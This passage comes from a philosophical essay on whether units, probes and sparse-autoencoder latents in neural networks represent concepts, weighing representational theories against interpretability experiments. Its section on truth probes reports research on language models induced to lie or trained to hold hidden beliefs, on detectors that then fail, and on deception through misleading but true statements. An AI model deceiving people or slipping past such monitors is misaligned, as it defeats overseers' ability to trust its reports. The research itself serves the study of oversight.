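*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference talk, gives little reason to hope that a better theory will break the tie. It argues that the best theories of biological representation are unlikely to apply to neural networks unchanged, and that a substantially different theory might no longer support the methods that interpretability borrowed from cognitive science.

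### Egan's gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan explains her view with a machine that adds. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into types that play the same causal role, and a second assigns numbers to those types. The machine adds because the states we map to 2 and 3 cause the state we map to 5. The first mapping picks out the vehicles, which are as real as anything else in science, and the second gives them content.

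Egan calls the explanatory part of a theory the "theory proper". It includes the mathematical function that the system computes, the algorithm and structures involved, and facts about what the internal states correlate with in the system's normal environment. For the French unit, it would include the weights through which é and ç activate the unit and the unit raises the probability of French words, and the fact that two thirds of the passages that activate it are French. This is enough to work out that the unit will help on 90 passages and do harm on 45, and adding that the unit represents French would not let us predict anything more.

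Egan calls that addition an "intentional gloss". It connects the theory to the ability we wanted to understand and helps people keep track of what a complicated system is doing. It can also stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet, as when the vision scientist David Marr called a structure EDGE. Most labels on sparse autoencoder latents are probably placeholders of this kind, since researchers assign labels like "French text" long before anyone has traced the latents' connections.

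The gloss has to fit what the system's states track, so nobody could justify interpreting those states as stock prices unless they tracked the market. But several glosses may pass this test, and the choice among them depends on what one is explaining. Egan would say that the frog's state represents a fly if we are interested in the frog's place in its environment, and a small dark moving thing if we are interested in how its visual system works. What counts as misrepresentation depends on this choice. The French unit misrepresents 55 passages under one gloss and 2 under the other, and neither figure gives the "real" error rate.

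Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't keep content outside the theory, because neuroscientists use it to find the vehicles. They look for activity that correlates with some variable, provisionally treat the activity as representing it, and then revise both. Mace and Roskies suspect that her view will collapse either into pragmatism about vehicles as well or into full realism. Their objection fits probes well, because a probe trained on French labels will generally find a different direction from one trained on accent labels. It's weaker against sparse autoencoders, which find directions before anyone labels them. (Even there the researcher chooses how many latents to allow, which can determine whether French gets one latent or several.)

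### Ramsey's challenge

Egan thinks the unit can have content as long as we remember where that content came from. William Ramsey would question whether the unit is a representation at all. *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), his book on cognitive science, opens with Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres that were supposed to carry the stars, although a turning Earth made them unnecessary. Ramsey thinks talk of representation has often outlived its purpose in a similar way.

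His demand, known as the job description challenge, is that anyone who calls a state a representation should say what it does in the system that makes it one. Being caused by one thing and causing another isn't enough. (Ward (2026) extends the challenge to states that direct behaviour.)

The French unit has a weak claim to be a representation by this standard. Accents raise its activation, and it raises the probability of French words. We could call it relay 4,017 and still trace everything it does. Ramsey more readily counts structures that stand in for other structures as representations. He says a toy car uses a representation when it gets through an S-shaped tunnel by following a groove of the same shape, though one critic objected that a key would then represent a lock. On this view, the board inside Othello-GPT has a much better claim than the French unit, because the relations among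 its squares contribute to the result. Catalogues of latents mostly label single units, so most of their entries would have the weaker kind of claim.

*Representation Re-construed* resists Ramsey's conclusion by proposing that states which merely respond to something count as representations only in systems that we construe as organisms. Whether the French unit represents anything would then depend on whether we construe language models that way. Egan rejects Ramsey's requirement that a theory shouldn't turn representations into mere relays. She thinks any successful reduction will ultimately explain representations in terms of such relays, just as biochemistry explains life without mentioning a vital force.

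### Pragmatism and interpretivism

Rosa Cao goes further than Egan by extending the pragmatic element beyond content. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond reads her as holding that whether something is a representation at all depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it. Roughly, a state qualifies if researchers can repeatedly pick it out and change it to get the effects they would expect from its supposed content. The French unit would qualify if researchers could turn it up and reliably get more French.

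*What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes at least four notions of representation, from conscious thoughts to patterns of activity that vary with something of interest. Baker, Cao and colleagues sort the scientific uses of the word into three levels: states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. They don't think the later levels are more correct, because each suits a different kind of research. The French unit represents both French and accents at the first level. At the third, "French" looks like the better description if later layers use the unit only to predict French words.

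According to interpretivism, which Daniel Dennett defended in the 1980s, a system as a whole has a belief if the interpretation that best makes sense of its behaviour attributes that belief to it. Egan says her view differs from interpretivism because she thinks vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

An interpretivist would ask about the whole model before asking about the unit. Suppose the unit fires on a Spanish recipe and makes French words slightly more probable, but the model still continues in fluent Spanish. The best interpretation is surely that the model takes the recipe to be Spanish, so the unit's firing can't be a belief that it's French. It might be evidence for French that the rest of the model outweighed. If the model switched to French, we could reasonably say that it noticed the accents and drew a bad conclusion, or that it mistook the language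 from the start, and an interpretivist can accept that neither interpretation is better.

### Judging a label by what it predicts

Richmond offers no definition of representation and argues that we can understand why representational explanations work without one. He proposes that they let us use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, researchers describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in terms of the motions of the sun and moon, which helps them work out what the gears do, whether or not bronze can "really" represent the moon. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* takes a more realist position but agrees that scientists can legitimately appeal to representations before philosophers have explained content, and compares the case to those of genes and species.

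If we describe the unit as representing French, we are using a regularity in text (passages in French usually continue in French) as a model of what the network does. Richmond treats misrepresentations as cases that the model leaves out, much as mineralogists set aside imperfect crystals. The "French" description would leave out 45 of the unit's 135 firings, while "accented letters" would leave out 1 but would model only what makes the unit fire.

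The table compares how well some labels predict two things. The first is whether the unit fires on each of the 1,000 passages. The second is whether each of the 135 firings lowers or raises the loss, assuming that a firing lowers it when the label is true of the passage and raises it when the label is false.

| Label | Firing predicted correctly (of 1,000) | Help or harm predicted correctly (of 135) |
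|---|---|---|
| Accented letters | 998 | 89 |
| French | 945 | 135 |
| French or accented letters | 990 | 90 |
| Contrived condition | 1,000 | 90 |

If content is a gloss, a researcher who wants to know which texts will activate the unit is right to call it an accent unit, and one who wants to know why the model has it, or why the model switched to French halfway through a Spanish recipe, is right to call it a French unit. This differs from the case of the two companies that use one model differently, because both researchers could be studying the same model in the same deployment.

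The contrived condition gets the highest score in the first column only because someone built it from these passages. Its two exceptions don't help predict the latent's activity on other passages, so a fair comparison has to use new text. Testing on new text is also a way to settle disputes over labels. When one automatic label for a GPT-2 latent is "Arabic characters" and another mentions a fault in the text's encoding, we can test which better predicts the latent's activity on text that neither labeller saw.

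This pluralism doesn't make every label acceptable. "Text about food" would presumably serve both purposes badly. Two labels compete again once people use them to predict the same thing. Someone who calls the unit "French" and expects it to fire on French without accents will be wrong 9 times out of 10.

A drawback of the deflationary view is that a label means little without the purpose it serves. This is tolerable for a French unit but less so for a lie detector, whose users want to know whether the model takes its own statement to be false. A deflationist can tell them only how well the detector predicts the things they care about, and in which situations someone has tested it.

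### Yetman's conditions

Yetman argues that language models have representations even in the strict sense. A state represents something in this sense if it carries information about that thing and helps cause robust behaviour that depends on exploiting the information. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen.

Othello-GPT provides evidence against the main rival explanation, that a model has memorised a huge table of inputs and outputs. When Li and colleagues retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible openings and their continuations, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games.

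Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can settle the matter, though. Someone who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map or may have tried every road, so researchers also need to intervene on the internal states. But removing a state might change nothing because another state has the same function, so a null result is weak evidence that the state isn't used.

The French unit plausibly meets the conditions for representing French. It carries information about the language, later layers use it to predict French words, and removing it would make those predictions worse. Its robustness is doubtful, because it relies on a rule of thumb that fails on Spanish.

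Yetman discusses a similar case, in which the language model BERT often judged that one sentence followed from another if it reused the other's words. This shortcut works on common test sets but fails on sets that researchers designed to expose it. Yetman thinks that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and environment we want to explain. This is sensible, but it makes robustness depend on the researcher's interests, and a realist would want a fact that doesn't depend on them.

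Yetman also stays neutral about what determines content and, unlike Jacqueline Harding, doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent. Yetman's account meets much of Ramsey's demand because it describes a job that some states in language models do. It doesn't answer Egan, because the same state could do that job under more than one description.

### Whether a gloss can explain successful interventions

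The best argument for realism is that researchers use content to decide what to change in a network, and the results are often what that content would lead them to expect. The interventions on Othello-GPT's board are one example. Yetman describes another, in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value, and the model brought up the bridge unprompted and identified itself as the bridge. If these contents were just convenient labels, it would be a remarkable coincidence that researchers could use them to predict the results so well.

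Richmond replies to arguments of this type that stubbing your toe on a tree is good evidence that the tree exists, but doesn't show that some property makes all trees trees. Likewise, manipulating a vector shows that the vector exists and has effects, but not that some property makes all representations representations. Egan can add that the vector's connections to later layers explain the effects, and that these connections are in the theory proper.

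This reply seems to work for the French unit. If a researcher increases the unit's activation in an English passage and the model produces French, the unit's connections to French words explain why. The result is as compatible with saying that the network now "thinks" the passage is French as with saying that it "thinks" there are accents and expects French to follow.

The Othello result is harder to explain away, because the researchers could predict how the legal moves would change across the whole board. To explain their success, one has to say that relations among the vehicles match relations among the squares, and that the network relies on this match. Egan could include these facts in the theory proper too. But Shea thinks that anyone who accepts them, and accepts that they explain behaviour, has conceded everything except the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is only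 verbal, because she thinks the explanation is complete without any claim about content.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's requirement that content belongs in the theory only if changing the content would change what the system does or how it does it, and argues that a well-known study of face recognition meets it. The French unit seems to fail the requirement, since "French" and "accented letters" are two descriptions of the same network doing the same things. The Othello board comes much closer to meeting it. Apart from the few symmetries that leave the game unchanged (the half-turn and a reflection in either long diagonal), a vehicle for one square couldn't come to represent another unless it affected different moves.

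## When a unit tracks a concept without representing it

Researchers who find a unit for French or for truth usually have weaker evidence than the interventions on the Othello board provide. They know that the unit predicts the concept, or that changing it pushes the output roughly the right way. Either can be true even if the network doesn't represent the concept.

### Probes and labels that work without the network's help

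A probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network, as the one that had learned the rules of Othello did. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language model with an older design than the transformer. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. They call this a control task. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have recognised the word and memorised its tag.

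A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

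*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the control task's assumption that a model's vectors can't contain the tags because the tags are random. The paper's method, which uses prompts to get answers from a model, got 74.48% of random tags right. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The objection has some merit. A vector that identifies a word also carries information about its random tag, in Dretske's sense, to a receiver that already has the list of words and tags. The control task therefore shows how little is needed for a vector to carry information, rather than showing that the information is missing.

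Researchers have adapted control tasks to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed in a patching experiment. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

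High selectivity is good evidence that a probe hasn't just memorised its labels, but it doesn't identify which of two correlated properties the probe has found, or whether the network uses either. A probe for French could easily be selective while detecting only accents, because the vectors vary systematically with accents but not with random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

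Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels that could be shuffled, so they need a different control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models, in which all the weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and each label was scored by whether a language model that had read it could pick out the tokens on which the latent was active. Anthropic's researchers had found earlier that such scores separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest the scores overlapped.

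This can happen because, in most versions of the experiment, "dog" enters the random network as the same vector every time, and random layers preserve much of that consistency. When each token instead received a fresh random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. Trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens their latents responded to. In trained networks, this range grew in later layers, while in random networks most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A label like "the word *dog*" is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, and a label that covers many different words is better evidence.

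In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In one version, the latents' directions were random and never changed. In another, training could move each direction only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. This still leaves some room for learning, because a direction of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a part of length 0.6 that can point anywhere perpendicular to the starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single latents pick out known concepts. Good scores on the standard tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

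A latent in a network with random weights can fire on the word "dog". A causal theorist can say that it represents the word, since the word reliably activates it, and an informational theorist will agree. On the other theories it represents nothing. It has no etiological function, because training did not select it. It affects later layers, but these effects don't amount to using the word "dog", because the network's output is noise. A deflationist can use the label "dog" to predict when the latent fires, but the network has no ability that the label could help explain. The causal theory seems too permissive here.

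### Information that nothing uses

A trained network may contain plenty of information that no later layer uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

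| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
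| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the model needed it, though they tested only six properties, so the evidence is weak. The probe decoded phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, and removing information about them severely harmed performance.

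Removing grammatical relations meant taking out 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Taking out 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. The evidence is much stronger for fine parts of speech, where the model got 56.5% of predictions right after random removal but only 12.3% after targeted removal. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct tags and retrained its last step, accuracy returned to 92.7%. So the damage seems to come from losing the tags themselves, rather than from something else the procedure destroyed.

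BERT does seem to make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word it has to predict is hidden, as in training. The experiment above left that word in the input. When the researchers hid it, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. The researchers changed only the vectors from which BERT makes its final prediction, so earlier layers may also have used the boundaries and left traces of them in those vectors, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

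If carrying information is enough for representation, the final vectors represent phrase boundaries. Dretske's own test wouldn't settle the matter, because it concerns what the vectors respond to, not what effects they have. Functional-role theories, structural theories that require the network to exploit a structure, and Yetman's conditions all imply that the final vectors don't represent phrase boundaries, or barely do. Teleosemantic theories can treat layers differently. If an early layer's phrase-boundary signal helped later layers and training kept it for that reason, the signal has a function there, but the residue in the final vectors may not. None of these theories implies that the residue is a misrepresentation, since it is accurate 85% of the time and nothing depends on it.

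### Truth and the properties that go with it

Truth probes have the opposite problem, since the model may well use what they detect. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes also did well on topics missing from their training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for the model LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", because a system's beliefs, if it has any, ought to respond sensibly to negation.

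| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 0.5, and the probes scored lower. The probes in the last column were trained on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, and they were still not much better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

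The probes may have tracked association, meaning whether the things a statement mentions go together. "Paris" and "France" go together in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that tracked only association and scored 0.82 on plain facts would score about 0.18 on their negations. The actual scores were about 0.4, so the probes were probably tracking a mixture of association and something else.

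Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded by changing the training data, and a little algebra explains why this should help. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *a* be 1 if its terms go together and −1 if they don't. Suppose the activation vector contains *t***u** + *a***v**, where **u** and **v** are perpendicular directions for truth and association. Without negation, *a* = *t*, so the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones is

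2(**u** + **v**).

With negation, *a* = −*t*, and the same subtraction gives 2(**u** − **v**). A probe that learned the direction **u** + **v** from plain statements will therefore give a negated statement the score

(**u** + **v**) · (*t***u** − *t***v**) = *t*(|**u**|² − |**v**|²).

If the association part is longer, this has the wrong sign every time, and the probe does worse than chance. But if half of the training statements are negated, the **v** terms cancel and the difference between the averages is 2**u**. Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about which country a city is in, and did something similar by mixing "is larger than" with "is smaller than". Probes trained on either mixture did better on unfamiliar kinds of statement.

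Marks and Tegmark also changed the probe. A standard linear probe looks for the best boundary between true and false examples, which can tilt its direction away from a feature to avoid interference from others. They instead used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. To test whether the model uses this direction, they added it to the activations for false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and measured how far the model moved towards answering TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no movement and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the standard probe trained on plain statements about cities scored 0.13. The difference between averages scored 0.77 with the same training data and 0.85 with negations added, so most of the improvement in this model came from the new kind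 of probe.

The feature could also track probability, since true sentences are often more likely. Negation again separates the two, because the largest LLaMA-2 model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on likely and unlikely text, and it did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability diverge. So the model must have something closer to truth than probability. They acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

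If a probe has found association, none of the theories easily supports the label "truth". On a causal or informational theory, the direction represents association, and it correctly represents the terms in "Paris is not in France" as associated. On a teleosemantic theory, the direction could in principle represent truth and often misrepresent it. But association is itself useful for predicting the next word, so there is no need to suppose that training kept the direction as a sign of truth. On a role theory, what the direction represents depends on whether it influences what the model asserts and denies, or only which words the model predicts. A deflationist may keep the label for plain statements, as long as nobody relies on it to build a lie detector.

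Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one possible reason why a text predictor would track truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its loss on the tokens that followed. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. This gives teleosemantic theories a history in which training selects a direction because it tracks truth. But tracking truth helps prediction here because the statement after a true one will probably be true as well, so a theory that assigns content by what benefits the consumer might assign the content "this is a reliable text".

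Work from 2026 suggests that the problem Levinstein and Herrmann identified persists in a different form. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two activation probes, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When prompts induced models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and every detector except the judge did much worse. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, adds that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would correctly not flag those statements, so it would be a mistake to label it a deception probe.

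### Latents with holes in them

Sometimes a latent's label fits most inputs, but the exceptions are odd. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) asked the small language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and looked for SAE latents that tracked them. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activations. Another latent, 1085, was active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word.

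Latent 1085 supplied the missing "starts with S" information. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it affected the model's answer about "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption because the more specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

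The penalty that makes an SAE sparse can cause its latent for the letter S to stay off on the word "short". Suppose the model's vector for "short" is **s** + **w**, where **s** and **w** are perpendicular directions of length one for the letter and the word. An SAE with a separate latent for each needs both at strength 1, so its penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along **s** + **w** can reconstruct the same vector at strength √2 ≈ 1.41, which gives a smaller penalty as long as the S latent stays off.

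Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not fire whenever the specific one was present. They then found this absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that newer designs still often miss the real features, even when none is a special case of another. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth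 recovered 43%.

A label can also be too broad or too narrow without absorption. In another SAE, one latent is active on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on words starting with capital "L". Someone who read only a few examples could label either one "starts with L".

The network's own direction for "starts with S" was active as usual on "short", and the network handled the word correctly. Only latent 6510 stayed off, and it belongs to the SAE, which the researchers trained afterwards to describe the network, so its inactivity need not be a misrepresentation of the word. An informational or causal theorist who treats the latent as a representation will have to give it a content such as "starts with S and isn't *short*", which is the contrived condition again. A teleosemantic theorist should consider what each was trained to do. The network's direction was trained to help predict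 text, while the latent was trained to help reconstruct vectors using few active latents, which it does well by staying off here. On a functional-role theory the content belongs to the direction, since adding to it makes the model favour S whichever latent supplies the addition. For a deflationist, the label "starts with S" is fine for browsing a catalogue of latents, but such a label is dangerous if the concept is something like "is being deceptive" and someone assumes the concept is absent whenever the latent is inactive.

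### Patches that create what they seem to find

Interventions are supposed to avoid these problems by testing what the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a way they can fail. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then replaces the second run's activation along one direction with the first run's. If the model now completes the second prompt with "Paris", that direction seems to represent the landmark's location.

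Now suppose that one direction in the layer differs between the two prompts but has no effect on anything later, and another could push the output towards "Paris" but is the same for both prompts. Call them disconnected and dormant. Write an activation as a pair of numbers, one for each direction, and let the Eiffel Tower activation be (1, 0) and the Colosseum activation (−1, 0). Patch along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have strengths 1/√2 and −1/√2 along it, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

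(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The dormant direction has gone from 0 to 1, and the model outputs "Paris", even though the network never uses that direction to distinguish the two landmarks. The patch converted a difference that doesn't affect the output into a signal that does.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. They searched for a direction that had the desired effect when patched, and found one in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also think dormant directions explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in a model by changing layers where the fact isn't stored. They don't reject patching, though. In the same task, they found a direction in the main stream of activations, which layers read from and add to, that passed further checks on how the model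 uses it.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations everyone would accept can also count as illusions by this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The first point seems right if having a disconnected part is enough to make a direction an illusion, because most directions in such a layer have one. But patching only along the part that later layers read is a simple check that doesn't depend on the definition. In the example, both prompts have strength 0 along that part, so this patch does nothing. If the activations had been (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the same patch would still have changed the answer, and there would be no reason to object to the disconnected part.

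More recent results also count against treating a successful intervention as conclusive evidence of representation. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did as well as ordinary ones at making targeted edits to a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Marks and Tegmark derived a direction from likely and unlikely text that was poor at classifying truth, but adding it still moved the 13-billion-parameter model 0.70 of the way from FALSE to TRUE. They couldn't fully explain this. One possible reason is that truth and probability are very closely correlated in the statements they tested it on.

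The diagonal direction in the example meets an informational standard, because its strength differs between the two landmarks. It would also pass the pragmatic test that Richmond finds in Cao, because patching it has the expected effect. That is awkward for the pragmatist, who would presumably want to add that the network must produce such effects without intervention. Functional-role theories handle the case better. They require the same item to have both the normal causes and the normal effects, and here one half of the direction has the causes while the other half could have the effects. On an etiological theory, the direction represents nothing, because training never rewarded the combination of the two halves for anything. Structural theories give the same result if they count only relations the network is already sensitive to.

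### Mistaken or mislabelled

When a unit that represents something fires on an input that its label doesn't describe, either the unit is misrepresenting the input or the label is wrong. We can't settle which by counting the exceptions, because a label contrived to fit every activation would have none, even if it were wrong.

It helps more to make the unit obey the label and see whether the network does better. Take the French unit, and assume as before that firing on French lowers the loss by 0.4 nats and firing on anything else raises it by 0.3. To make it obey "French", a researcher would switch it off on 45 passages and on for the 10 French ones it missed. The gain is

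45 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.4 = 17.5 nats.

To make the unit match the label "accented letters", she would switch it on for the one accented French passage it missed and off for the one unaccented French passage where it fired. The first change gains 0.4 nats and the second loses 0.4, so there is no net improvement. The later layers use the unit as a sign of French, so exceptions to the label "French" count as mistakes. If correcting those exceptions made the network worse, the label would need to change.

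A contrived label such as "wherever firing happens to help" would score at least as well, so here too the researcher has to test the labels on new text. The test also favours theories that look at what a state's consumers do with it. Neander could accept all the test's results and still say that the unit represents accents. To find what she would count as mistakes, a researcher would look at what activates the unit rather than at the effects of its firing.

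Latent 6510 is easy to classify because the network handles "short" correctly when the latent is inactive. For a truth direction, one can compare the probe's output with the model's behaviour. Suppose the probe classifies "Paris is not in France" as true. If the model goes on to treat the statement as false, it isn't using the direction to judge the statement, and the label is wrong. If the model treats the statement as true, and shifting its activations along the direction towards "false" corrects the error, it's reasonable to say that the direction represents truth and has misrepresented this statement.

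If a model may be lying, its behaviour no longer shows what it believes, so the comparison needs other evidence. Cooney used the models' written reasoning. The judge that reads this reasoning was the only detector that remained accurate, at 0.82, and Cooney attributes this partly to the models having been chosen because their beliefs could be read in their reasoning.

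## Which internal item carries the content: layers, token positions and model versions

To compare a truth probe with a model's behaviour, a researcher has to find the same internal item more than once. She trains the probe at one layer and token position in one version of the model, then wants to use it elsewhere. Whether she can depends on which internal item carries the content (the vehicle) and on what counts as the same vehicle at another layer or in another version.

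### Vectors, regions, distances and weights

The vehicles of content, the internal items that carry it, could be regions of activation space instead of directions. Shea suggested clusters of activation vectors in 2007, and Feraz Azhar proposed polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, in 2016. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers, beginning with Andy Clark in 1993, discussed how to identify vehicles in neural networks long before interpretability researchers began to argue about directions.

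If clusters don't overlap, a vector belongs to only one of them, but it has a strength along every direction. The vector (3, 4) can represent French with strength 3 and food with strength 4, whereas clusters would need a separate group for French passages about food. Representing 20 independent yes-or-no properties would take 20 directions or about a million (2²⁰) clusters. Clusters are more natural for properties that exclude one another, such as parts of speech.

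Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we shouldn't expect only one kind of vehicle. Directions carry content, and so do the distances between activations that attention computes. An attention head (one of several attention mechanisms in a layer) scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, one derived from each token. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a high score between "it" and "class" could represent that the pronoun refers to the class, even if neither token's vector represents this.

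Like Shea, Mallory holds that a relation between vehicles represents something only if some operation exploits it. Recurrent networks, an older design, would fail this test, because they compress all the text read so far into a single vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of different words.

Mallory also separates the contents of activation vectors from those stored in weights. Weights stay the same whatever the input, so a weight can't represent that the current passage is French. At most it could represent something general, such as that é is a sign of French. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani would define the format of a representation by what the cognitive sciences need to explain, rather than by whether it intuitively resembles a picture or a sentence. This seems the right approach for networks, whose internal states give us little basis for such intuitions.

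### A single vector carries information only as part of a pattern

The whole activation vector looks like an obvious vehicle, since it's what the network computes for a token. But Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a single vector carries information only as a member of a pattern. The pattern for a task *D* is the set of vectors that the network computes at one place over all the inputs *s* in the task:

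*h*(*D*) = {*h*(*s*) | *s* ∈ *D*}.

*h*′ can have mutual information with a property *Z* only if *h*′ varies. If *h*′ always has the same value, learning that value doesn't reduce the uncertainty about *Z*, so H(*Z*|*h*′) = H(*Z*) and I(*Z*;*h*′) = 0. What the French unit indicates when it fires on one passage therefore depends on what it does on the other 999. If it fired on all of them, its firing would indicate nothing.

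Harding therefore takes the pattern to be the primary vehicle. An individual vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding the pattern, such as a probe. Harding measures the amount of information by how certain the probe's prediction is, whether or not it's correct. Errors still belong to individual vectors, because the vector for an input is what misrepresents that input.

One pattern can also carry several contents. In Harding's example, BERT has to fill in a hidden verb after "The man with the children", and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". The pattern might carry information about which nouns are singular and which noun is the subject. Removing the first could damage the second, so if BERT then did worse, we wouldn't know which it had been using.

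If the pattern is the vehicle, any change in the inputs changes the vehicle. The French unit would become a different vehicle as soon as somebody sent the model Portuguese. It seems better to treat the direction as the vehicle and say that the pattern helps to give it its content. This keeps Harding's point and allows the same vehicle to occur on new text.

### When two occurrences are the same vehicle

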